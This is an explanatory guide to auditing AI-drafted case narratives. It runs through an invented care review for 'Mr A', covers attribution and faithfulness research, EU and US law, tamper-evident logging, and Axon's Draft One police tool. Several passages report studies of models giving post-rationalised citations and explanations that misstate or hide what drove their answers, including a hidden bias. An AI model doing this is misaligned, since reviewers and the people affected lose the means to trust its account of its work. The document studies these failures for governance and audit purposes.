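# Tracing an AI-written narrative back to its prompt and source notes for governance review

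## How a prompt and notes become a narrative

A large language model is a program that continues a given text by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next. Hospitals, police forces, care services and compliance departments now use these models to draft documents about individual cases. Staff give the model a prompt, which is the instruction, and source notes, which are the case documents it should write from. The model returns a narrative, which is connected prose that reads as though one person had gone through the file. In medicine, the practice has already reached everyday record systems. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that listen to a consultation and draft a note for the clinician to edit.

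A governance reviewer decides whether an organisation can rely on an AI-written draft and the system behind it. The reviewer usually starts from the finished text and works backwards to what produced it. This is easier for someone who already understands how a prompt and notes become a narrative.

### The case of Mr A

Mr A is an invented patient, and all the counts in his case are invented too. He is 78, and a team is preparing his care review. The team gives the model five source notes. (Amlodipine, in the GP's note, is a common blood-pressure medicine.)

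| Note | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | GP | Aged 78, lives alone, takes amlodipine. |
| N2 | Ambulance crew | Fell in kitchen 9 March, no loss of consciousness. |
| N3 | Ward | No fracture; daughter reports two earlier falls this year. |
| N4 | Physiotherapist | Walks 20 metres with a frame, declined the stair test. |
| N5 | Social worker | Wants to go home; daughter worried. |

The prompt reads: "Summarise the notes for the care review in under 120 words. End with a recommendation." The model returns six sentences.

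- **S1** Mr A is 78, lives alone and fell in his kitchen on 9 March without losing consciousness.
- **S2** He has no fracture.
- **S3** He has fallen twice before this year.
- **S4** He walks 20 metres with a frame and could not manage stairs.
- **S5** He takes amlodipine, which can cause dizziness.
- **S6** He would benefit from residential care.

A reviewer checks each claim separately. A claim is one checkable statement, and a sentence may contain several. S1, for example, includes Mr A's age, that he lives alone, where and when he fell, and that he stayed conscious.

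### From the file to the finished text

Before the model does anything, a person or a search program chooses which documents to pass on. A fact left out at this stage cannot reach the narrative through the notes, and an out-of-date document can get in. Where software searches a store of documents and passes the results to the model, Patil and colleagues warn that institutions have to test the quality of the search and the age of the sources. Condensing the documents also loses information. Each of Mr A's notes is one line long, but in a real file the entry behind such a line might fill a page, and whoever shortened it has already decided what mattered.

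Software then pastes the notes and the prompt into a template. The two sentences that the care team typed are probably not the only instructions in it. Most models run with a system prompt, which is text that software places ahead of every request without showing it to the user. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose 1,700-word system prompt covers the length and tone of answers, among other things. The model receives the system prompt, the notes and the request as a single string, so a standing instruction to keep answers short could shorten a care summary and remove detail, even though nobody on the care team asked for that. Some systems also rewrite or trim the request before it reaches the model. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) calls this pre-processing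 a grey zone because a given system may or may not include it.

Software splits the string into tokens, which the model processes instead of words. A token may be a whole common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons for using tokens: new words keep appearing however large the vocabulary grows, and languages such as Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words. A drug name like "amlodipine" would probably become several tokens. Joining the tokens normally restores the original text.

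Now the writing begins. For every token in its vocabulary the model calculates a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If u(w) is the score of token w, and τ is a setting called temperature, the probability of w is

p(w) = exp(u(w)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(u(v)/τ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A sampling routine then picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become, at a temperature of 1, probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. Lowering the temperature thus favours the front-runner, and raising it evens out the field. Because the pick normally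 involves chance, identical requests can give different text.

The model adds the chosen token to the end of the string and repeats the calculation on the longer string. Each new token therefore depends on the model's earlier output as well as the notes, so wording near the start of a summary can influence everything after it.

At this step, a model can leave out a fact that was in front of it, reword one until the meaning shifts, or add one that no note contains. Suppose the model has written "Mr A fell in his kitchen on 9". The ambulance note makes "March" a very likely continuation. But training on large amounts of text also shapes every one of these probabilities, and it gives the model knowledge from training, meaning whatever it can write without any note. Nothing in the calculation labels a token as copied from a note or supplied from training. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang,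 Gu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for tracing text to its sources, writes the process as P(y | x, E, M, T, θ), the probability of an output y given the user's input x, outside documents E, the model M, its training data T and the parameters θ that training produced. The finished sentence does not show how much each of these contributed to that probability.

Many current models also write reasoning text before they answer. The answer draws on this text, so an assumption made there can carry over into the narrative. Outsiders rarely get to read it in full. OpenAI does not return reasoning tokens through its programming interface, but it reports how many there were, and it says the number can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands depending on the problem. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the company never returns the raw text. Developers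 can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newer models return no reasoning text by default. Customers cannot always turn reasoning off either, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both reject requests to do so. The 53 words about Mr A could therefore follow thousands of tokens that nobody on the care team will read. Long reasoning can also cut the narrative short, because OpenAI counts it towards the output limit, and a response that hits the limit comes back incomplete, sometimes with no visible text.

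The model's output may pass through more software before anyone reads it. Hohensinner and colleagues put output filters and reformatting for the screen in the same grey zone as pre-processing. A filter might delete a sentence, and a formatting rule might change a date or insert a standard heading. A reader of the finished document cannot tell such changes from the model's own writing.

The last step is human editing. Patil and colleagues expect clinicians to edit before they sign, and warn that AI-drafted notes can omit negatives (the ambulance crew's "no loss of consciousness" would be one), include unsupported details and distort timing. They give no measured rates for these errors. A careful editor can fix all of them, but may also add something true that she remembers from the ward and that no note contains. The final text then includes a claim that came from neither the notes nor the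 model.

### Support, origin and dependence

People who ask whether a claim "comes from the notes" may be asking whether the notes support the claim, whether the model took it from the cited note, or whether the claim would change if that note changed.

A note supports a claim when it states the claim or plainly implies it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, describe an intuitive test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed, in which the reviewer puts "According to" and the source's name in front of the statement and checks whether the result is true. "According to the ambulance note, Mr A fell in his kitchen on 9 March" passes if the note says or plainly implies this. Worledge and colleagues point out that the same sources would still corroborate the sentence if another model had produced it. A reviewer can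 therefore check whether a note supports a claim by comparing the two texts, without access to the model, but the result is not evidence of how the sentence was produced.

A claim's origin concerns what happened inside the model during the run that produced it. A claim depends on a note if changing or removing the note would change how often the model writes the claim over many runs.

Even in a very short answer, a cited document can support a statement without being the model's source for it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", answers Berlin, and cites a document containing exactly that statement. The model could have taken the answer from that document or from its training, the two cases the paper contrasts. It could also have taken the answer from a duplicate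 document.

| How the answer arose | Does the cited document support it? | Did it come from that document? | Would it change without that document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model took it from the document and had no other source for it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model produced it from training, then cited a document that agreed | Yes | No | No |
| The model took it from the document, but a second document contains the same fact | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

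Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalisation" for answering from training and then finding a citation to fit. They count a citation as faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. That causal condition covers both origin (whether the statement came from the document) and dependence (whether the statement would change without it). Duplicate documents are a reason to separate the two. If a reviewer deleted the cited document and saw no change, they might conclude that the model had ignored it, when the model had used it but could get the same information from a duplicate.

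*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that a model can change its citation without changing its answer. The researchers gave a small open model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of another passage, the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model still answered Heath Ledger but now cited the television episode, although the passage about Ledger was still there and still supported the answer. This single case establishes only that this can happen, but it is enough to rule out treating a citation as a record of where a claim came from.

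Dependence is more practical to test than origin. Worledge and colleagues define a source's contribution by comparison with a model that never had it. Their definition concerns training data, so the comparison in principle means training a second model. For a note in a prompt, a reviewer can make the equivalent comparison easily by deleting the note and sending the request again. Origin can't be tested this directly from outside, so a reviewer mostly has to infer it.

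### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

A reviewer can also ask the model why it wrote something, and it will usually give a fluent answer. Researchers judge such answers on two separate properties. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The paper gives the example of a system in which a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, supplies the reasons for another model's decision. The generator has learned to produce reasons that sound right, but nothing guarantees that they are the real ones. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,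 adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps its user reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. Sun also notes that a readable, persuasive explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measures faithfulness by comparing the factors that an explanation implies were influential with the factors that actually were. For example, if a model attributes a recommendation to a patient's age and blood pressure when age and sex actually influenced it, the explanation wrongly includes blood pressure and omits sex. Matton found both kinds of error. On a test of social bias, some explanations hid the effect of the bias, and on medical questions, some misstated which evidence had influenced the answer.

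Researchers use "faithful" in two senses, so the word needs care in suppliers' documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness to the input, which is how well the output reflects what the user provided, from faithfulness to the model's own decision process, and reports that many researchers confuse them. Faithfulness to the input is close to what "support" means here. A supplier that advertises a high faithfulness score may have measured only whether its narratives agree with the notes, not whether the model's explanations of those narratives are true.

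## Deciding how much of the process a reviewer must understand

A reviewer can compare Mr A's six sentences with his five notes in a few minutes. Specialists would need far longer, and the supplier's cooperation, to work out what the model computed while it wrote the sentences. Few reviews have to go that far, but comparing the texts isn't always enough. How much of the process a reviewer must understand depends mainly on how people will use the narrative and on what the law entitles its subject to know.

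### Four levels of understanding

The four levels in this table are a new ordering, which no law or standard uses. The costs are rough comparisons.

| Level | Question it answers | Access it needs | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Record | What went into the model, what came out, and what did people or software change afterwards? | Logs of the notes, full prompt, model version, settings, raw output and edits | Low if logging starts before the first draft; afterwards the information may be gone |
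| 2 Support | Do the notes state or plainly imply each claim? | The notes and the narrative | A reader's time for every document |
| 3 Dependence | Which changes to the notes or instructions change the text? | Permission to send altered requests to the same deployment many times | Hours or days for each system |
| 4 Internals | What computation inside the model produced the text? | The model's parameters and intermediate calculations, usually held by the supplier | Specialist work, often lasting weeks or more |

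A reviewer who has only the finished text cannot tell what the model received. If the physiotherapist corrected N4 the day before Mr A's review but the software sent the old version, the narrative would read just as smoothly. With a record, the reviewer can see which version the model received and whether an editor added a sentence afterwards. If the supplier provides a summary of the model's reasoning text, that belongs in the record too, but it is also text from a model and does not give the reviewer access to the internals.

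A complete record can still contain a wrong narrative. The physiotherapist wrote that Mr A declined the stair test, but S4 describes him as unable to manage stairs. The log would hold both sentences, but someone would have to compare them to notice the mismatch. Any organisation can make this comparison without anything from the supplier.

Support is also different from truth. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a conceptual survey of explainability in language models, defines a truthful explanation as one that agrees with external facts or accurately reflects the source. A case narrative can accurately reflect its source without agreeing with the facts. If Mr A's daughter is mistaken about the earlier falls, a narrative that repeats her report accurately will pass at level 2 and still mislead the care team. None of the four levels tests whether the notes are true, so somebody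 who knows Mr A, or who can ask him, has to check them.

Level 3 catches drafts in which every claim passes individually but the model is responding to the wrong things. Suppose a Mrs A has notes that match Mr A's in everything but sex, and the model regularly recommends support at home for her and residential care for him. Every factual sentence in both narratives could agree with the notes, and a reviewer with only one of the files would have nothing to compare it with. The reviewer would find the difference by sending both versions repeatedly and counting the recommendations. Running the original request and five versions, each with one note removed, 20 times each would produce 120 narratives to read, so it makes more sense to test a system this way before adopting it than to test every document.

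Such tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. A model might treat one unusual phrase in a ward note as a cue to recommend residential care, and a reviewer who never altered that phrase would miss this. Specialists with access to the model's internals might find it, although so far they can trace only parts of a large model's computation. Examining the internals could also help where a duplicate note masks the model's use of another, as in the Berlin example.

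The higher levels mostly rely on the lower ones. A reviewer can't repeat a request without a record of it, and she can't count how often a claim appears before she has identified it. Reaching a higher level also doesn't make a lower one unnecessary. Specialists who understood every calculation in the model would still have to read the physiotherapist's note to learn that Mr A declined the stair test.

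The understanding a reviewer needs also differs from the explanation other people should get. Herrera cites a scheme with six audiences for explanations (developers, designers, owners, users, regulators and society) and notes that users want intelligibility and fairness, while regulators need formal justification and something they can audit. A developer looking for errors may want scores for each part of the input, whereas a patient may learn more from an analogy. Mr A probably has no use for 120 narratives, but he might well want to know that the recommendation changes when the note about his walking changes.

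### What European law asks for

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment deals with what an organisation must explain to a person about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received showed her credit standing as very good, which contradicted that assessment.

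The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judges interpreted these words by their purpose. The GDPR also lets people contest an automated decision and give their own view, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The judges concluded that people may therefore demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" rules out an explanation that merely sounds right, so the legal requirement is close to what researchers call faithfulness.

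The expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice held that a company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The judges suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

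That suggestion corresponds to level 3. It also resembles what Herrera calls contrastivity, which is how well an explanation shows why a model chose one class over another. A credit score is much easier to explain this way than a narrative. An analyst can change an income figure and read the new score, but a model's text varies by chance, so a reviewer needs many runs of each version of the input. The judgment also implies that level 4 material alone would not satisfy the duty, since a file of model parameters is even less intelligible than a formula.

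How far the ruling applies beyond credit scoring is uncertain. The Court was interpreting a right that concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Mr A's care team reads the draft, edits it and makes its own decision. On a plain reading, his review falls outside the ruling. However, in an earlier credit-scoring case, SCHUFA Holding (2023), the same court treated producing a score as the automated decision where another company draws strongly on that score. A lawyer for Mr A could argue that a team which nearly always adopts the model's recommendation also draws strongly on it. But neither case concerned a written draft that a professional reviews, and it would be even harder to apply them to a narrative that makes no recommendation.

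Mr A also has a simpler right, access to his personal data, which does not depend on automation. The judges distinguished this right, which lets people check that data about them are correct, from the explanation of a decision. On that reasoning, he could ask for the narrative and the notes and do a level 2 check himself. But his file also contains information about his daughter, and her rights might limit what he receives.

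Suppliers may refuse to disclose system prompts or model details because they are trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The organisation must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person requesting access may see. A regulator may therefore see material that neither Mr A nor the hospital can obtain.

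The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires suppliers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to provide instructions that cover its capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, watching for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and being able to disregard or override its output. A supplier could meet much of this with good documentation and test results, without giving customers access to the model's internals.

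Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must also have based the decision on the system's output, but Article 86 does not include the word "solely", so it fits a draft that a person reviews better than the GDPR right does.

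Whether a drafting tool counts as high-risk is a separate question. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. It exempts some listed systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, but not those that profile people. A tool that only condenses Mr A's notes could plausibly qualify for the exemption, but the case is weaker for one that evaluates his health and recommends residential care.

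Under the Act as adopted, all three articles were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements for those uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay covered the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, but Article 86 is in another chapter. Parliament and the Council have to approve any such change, so a reviewer should take the dates from the current consolidated text, not from a summary written before August 2026.

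### Clinical software and banks in the United States

Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions has not counted as a medical device under US law. One condition is that a health professional can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient. In its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for plain-language information on such things as the inputs, the underlying method and how the developer validated it.

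A clinician could independently review most of Mr A's narrative. She can check the 20 metres against the physiotherapist's note, and check in a drug reference that amlodipine can cause dizziness. S6 recommends residential care without a reason, so she has nothing to review there. If the supplier had the model add reasons, the difference between the American and European tests would matter. Suppose the model wrote that Mr A needs residential care because he has fallen repeatedly and lives alone. If the facts are right and the reasoning is clinically sound, the clinician can judge the recommendation for herself, even if something else in the notes actually led the model to it. But under the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an explanation that names the wrong cause would fail. The FDA's condition is thus mostly about justification, which a reviewer can examine at levels 1 and 2 with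 good documentation, whereas explaining what the model actually did requires at least level 3.

The FDA's test is also meant only to help decide whether software is a medical device, so passing it does not show that the software writes good summaries.

Banks have long experience of reviewing models that they did not build, but their main US guidance no longer helps much with AI-written text. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. The agencies excluded generative AI, which writes text, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A tool that writes narratives would hardly fit the guidance anyway, since the agencies define a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. For tools outside the scope, they tell each bank to use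 its own risk management and governance practices to guide its choice of controls. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, although supervisors can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

Parts of the guidance are useful by analogy. The agencies accept that examining a model's theoretical construction may be impractical in some cases, and that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may work better. They also recognise that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods. A bank should still try to understand the product's design and performance and keep monitoring whether it remains accurate and fit for its purpose, and a hospital that buys a drafting tool is in much the same position.

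When the agencies published the guidance, they promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the request would come "in the near future". It had still not appeared on 9 July, when *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy CRA, called it "planned". That is the latest date for which its status is confirmed.

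The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice of 4 November, announces a new framework to help OCC examiners evaluate banks' everyday use of "super intelligence", the US administration's current name for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse increase. Examiners may classify a use by those consequences, the system's authority to act and the degree of human oversight, more than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

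The OCC used AI to help prepare this framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Many organisations propose the same arrangement for their own documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability as one factor in classifying a use, along with others such as whether a decision can be reversed, how it affects customers and how sensitive the data are. Under the framework, human review can mean approving each output before anyone uses it, or monitoring the system with a practical ability to intervene. The firm also points out that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework is evidence of what examiners may ask about, but it does not set a fixed standard for AI-written reports.

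### Whether checking the output is enough

One position is that reviewers need only check a drafting tool's output against the sources. An error in a draft is on the page, where a reader can find it. S4 needs the same correction whether the model misread N4, filled a gap from its training or copied a phrase from another kind of report. Organisations already treat human authors this way. A consultant who signs a junior doctor's letter checks it against the chart without asking the junior doctor to explain their thinking. The OCC's example of internal drafting supports this position up to a point, since the tool takes no action and the text has no consequences until a person acts on it.

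The argument depends on the reviewer having all the relevant notes, reading them, and being able to check everything important in the text. Mr A's narrative fails on the last point, because no note can confirm that he would benefit from residential care. A reviewer with one file also can't see a pattern across hundreds, such as different recommendations for men and women. And after weeks of good drafts, a busy clinician may stop opening the notes. This over-reliance, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires organisations to guard against, weakens the human check without leaving any trace in the finished document.

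Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send requests and read the answers, which is all a customer could do at level 3. The researchers argue that access to a model's internal workings allows much closer scrutiny, because auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that make the model misbehave, study how it represents information, and retrain it slightly to see whether hidden abilities emerge. They also want "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

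Developers can object that such access would expose valuable technology. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work through restricted interfaces or in secure facilities, under legal duties of confidentiality. Under the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, disputed secrets similarly go to an authority or court, so confidentiality limits who may examine them but does not prevent the review.

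A harder objection is that access does not guarantee understanding. *Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, notes that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate or unstable, and that requiring explainability may keep banks from using models that perform better. It suggests that regulators could accept a complex model with limited explainability if the bank assesses the risks properly and adds adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, it considers tighter limits, such as restricting the kinds of exposure a complex model may cover.

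That trade-off applies only partly to narratives. A bank can often compare a model's predictions with what later happened, so it has some evidence of performance even when nobody can explain the predictions. But nobody can see how Mr A would have done under the recommendation the team rejected. With so little feedback from outcomes, good average performance is a weaker substitute for understanding what a recommendation depends on.

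Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different things. Casper and colleagues are writing about audits of whole AI systems, where a dangerous behaviour may be rare and may never show up in ordinary use. People who defend output checks are usually thinking about one document with its sources attached. Their argument is sound for that document's factual claims, and access to the model's internals would add little. It is weaker for a system that will write thousands of recommendations. Even there, most organisations would at first gain more from outside-the-box material, such as the system prompt, the supplier's test results and a notice whenever the model changes, than from the model's parameters. This material is easy to provide and can be read without a specialist.

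### Matching the level to the use

These considerations suggest checking the document and the system separately. Someone checks each document before it is used, at a level a working professional can manage. The organisation tests the system less often but in more depth, before adopting it and again whenever the supplier changes the model or someone changes the prompt. The levels below are recommendations based on the consequences of an error and the chances of catching it. In some places the law will require more.

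| Use | Every document | The system, before use and after changes | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | Level 1 in basic form; level 2 for claims that matter | Level 2 on a sample | Colleagues can query and correct the text, and it triggers no action by itself. A memo that will settle a decision about a person belongs in the last row. |
| Discharge summary | Levels 1 and 2, including a check for missing facts | Level 3 on a sample, mainly for omissions and for details that no note contains | The next clinician may act on the summary without seeing the notes, and a wrong drug or a missing negative can cause harm quickly. |
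| Police report | Levels 1 and 2, with the officer confirming anything that rests on memory | Level 3, including changes to details such as a suspect's ethnicity that should not affect the account | The report can influence charges and become evidence. The defence may need to separate the officer's account from the model's wording, and California already requires police to keep the first AI draft. |
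| Benefits or care decision | Levels 1 and 2, with a person writing the reasons for the decision | Level 3 for every recommendation the system can make; level 4 work by the supplier or an independent evaluator where staff rely heavily on those recommendations | The person may lose money, care or a home, and may have a right to an explanation. No source note can confirm a recommendation, and unfair patterns appear only across many cases. |

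## Keeping a record that lets the narrative be reconstructed

A good record lets someone who was not there reassemble the request and follow the text from the model's raw output to the signed document. Repeating the request usually produces different wording, so the record has to contain the original output as well as all the inputs.

### What to store

| Item | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
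| Source notes | The exact text sent, with each note's author, date and version | Staff may correct or delete the originals later. |
| Retrieved extracts | Any passages that a search program added, in order, with the search terms | The model may have received only part of a document. |
| Full prompt | The user's request, the system prompt and the template, each with a version number | A hidden instruction can change what the narrative includes. |
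| Model and route | The exact model version, the provider and the interface | One model can behave differently through different routes. |
| Settings | The values requested and the values accepted | The provider may not apply what the software asked for. |
| Raw output | The complete text before any filter or formatting, and why the model stopped | A reviewer can separate the model's wording from later changes and spot a response that hit its length limit. |
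| Edits | Old and new wording, author and time, including changes by software | A reviewer can tell who added a claim. |
| Sign-off | Who signed, when, which version, and the statement they accepted | The signature covers one particular text. |

The record has to include the source notes word for word, because a link to a patient's file shows whatever the file contains on the day someone opens it. A health worker told California legislators about an AI system that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user. The patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. *SB 524* (2025), the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI-written police reports, attributes the error to a statistical association between HIV and needles. Nobody can confirm that explanation from the text alone, but a reviewer with the exact transcript could at least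 find the word "needles" and see what it referred to.

The record needs both the settings the software first requested and the settings used to generate the narrative, because the provider may not accept the original request. For example, if a model doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off, the software might resend the rejected request with reasoning on. A log of only the first attempt would then show the wrong settings for the narrative.

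### Making later changes visible

A record is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can quietly rewrite it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design that makes rewriting detectable. One of the paper's invented scenarios resembles Mr A's case. A health system notices that patients with abnormal test results are getting late follow-up, and that in many of these cases the clinician used an AI drafting assistant. Investigators need to know which version was active, which prompt templates it used, and how often clinicians accepted its text almost unchanged. In many organisations this information is scattered across supplier documents, configuration files and email threads.

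The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs report events, such as a change to a prompt template, as they happen, and people enter their own decisions, such as approving a new model version. The storage layer keeps these events in an append-only log, where software can add entries but cannot change or delete them. In the use layer, auditors filter the log to rebuild a timeline or compare two versions of a system.

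The storage layer relies on hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, while changing even one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text except by guessing the text and checking. In the researchers' prototype, each log entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. If eₙ is the nth entry and hₙ its hash,

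hₙ = SHA-256(eₙ together with hₙ₋₁),

where SHA-256 is a widely used hash function and the first entry uses a fixed starting value. Suppose someone alters the log entry for Mr A's physiotherapy note after the event. The hash of the altered entry no longer matches the stored one, and an auditor's program that recalculates the chain from the start will report where the first mismatch occurs.

The chain alone can't prove that nobody has altered or shortened the log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can use it to confirm this. Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes verification. Cryptographic signatures and external timestamps, which the researchers give as stronger options, help here. If the hospital sends the latest hash to an outside body every evening,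 it can't rewrite anything from before that evening without creating a mismatch with the outside copy.

Hashes also reveal only changes made after an event was logged, so they cannot detect entries that were false from the start or events that nobody logged. The researchers acknowledge that a log establishes the order of events but not their causes. If recommendations for residential care rose the week after someone changed the prompt, the log would date both, but only a test could show whether the new prompt caused the increase. So far the researchers have shown that a small software library can do the logging. They leave for future research how auditors use such logs and whether keeping them changes anyone's behaviour.

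### Draft One and the disappearing drafts

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, also sells Draft One, which drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), software first transcribes the recordings. The officer then chooses which ones to use, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether anyone was arrested, and can type or dictate extra details. In Axon's records system, Draft One also uses whatever the officer has already entered in other parts of the report. The model writes a draft from all this, and the officer edits and signs it.

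In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, used public records and Axon's manuals to show that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later one. If a police force used another company's records system, the officer copied the text into it, and the draft was lost when the browser window closed. An Axon product manager had said in a public discussion that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", explaining that the company wanted to spare its customers "disclosure headaches". If a report described a threatening gesture, nobody could later tell from the system whether the officer or the model had added it.

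Axon's log of Draft One use identifies the user and the recordings, and contains the officer's answers about the incident and the statement the officer signed. A supervisor can use it to catch an officer who changes the incident type to get round a restriction on the tool. But in 2025 police forces struggled to obtain even a list of the reports written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports, but only because its officers had to include a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon itself tracked which reports used Draft One, and exported the data for one Colorado force that was struggling with a records request.

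Axon told Ars Technica that Draft One mirrors existing police practice, in which "only the final, approved report is saved and discoverable" (*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, 2025). Another Axon representative compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every draft. EFF answered that a word-processed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines text from Axon's system and the officer. EFF has the better argument on who wrote what, because a court can ask an officer why she deleted her own sentence, but neither she nor anyone else can reliably recall a paragraph that a model wrote months ago.

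Without the drafts, police forces also lose the means to measure errors. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. A police sergeant explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, as Techdirt recounts in *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). An officer will always notice an error like that, but a line of dialogue from a crime drama might have looked plausible. Finding and counting such plausible errors would require both the saved draft and the audio.

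### What California requires, and what has changed

California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, has applied since 1 January 2026. A police report written wholly or partly with AI must identify the program and include a set disclosure. The officer must sign to verify that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail identifying the person who used the AI and any footage used. Drafts do not count as the officer's statement, which gives officers some protection if an agency discloses the drafts.

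The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as introduced that February, would have required a record of every draft, every change and the name of whoever made each change. The bill no longer included those requirements when the Assembly committee examined it in July. Neither version covered the prompt, the model version or the settings.

| Item | Bill as introduced | Law since January 2026 | Draft One with its new draft storage on |
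|---|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Keep | Keep | Stores it unedited |
| Later drafts and edits | Keep all, with the editor's name | No duty | Does not store edited versions |
| Recordings used | Identify video | Identify video and audio | Logs their identifiers |
| Officer's typed or spoken additions | No duty | No duty | Logs only that there were some |
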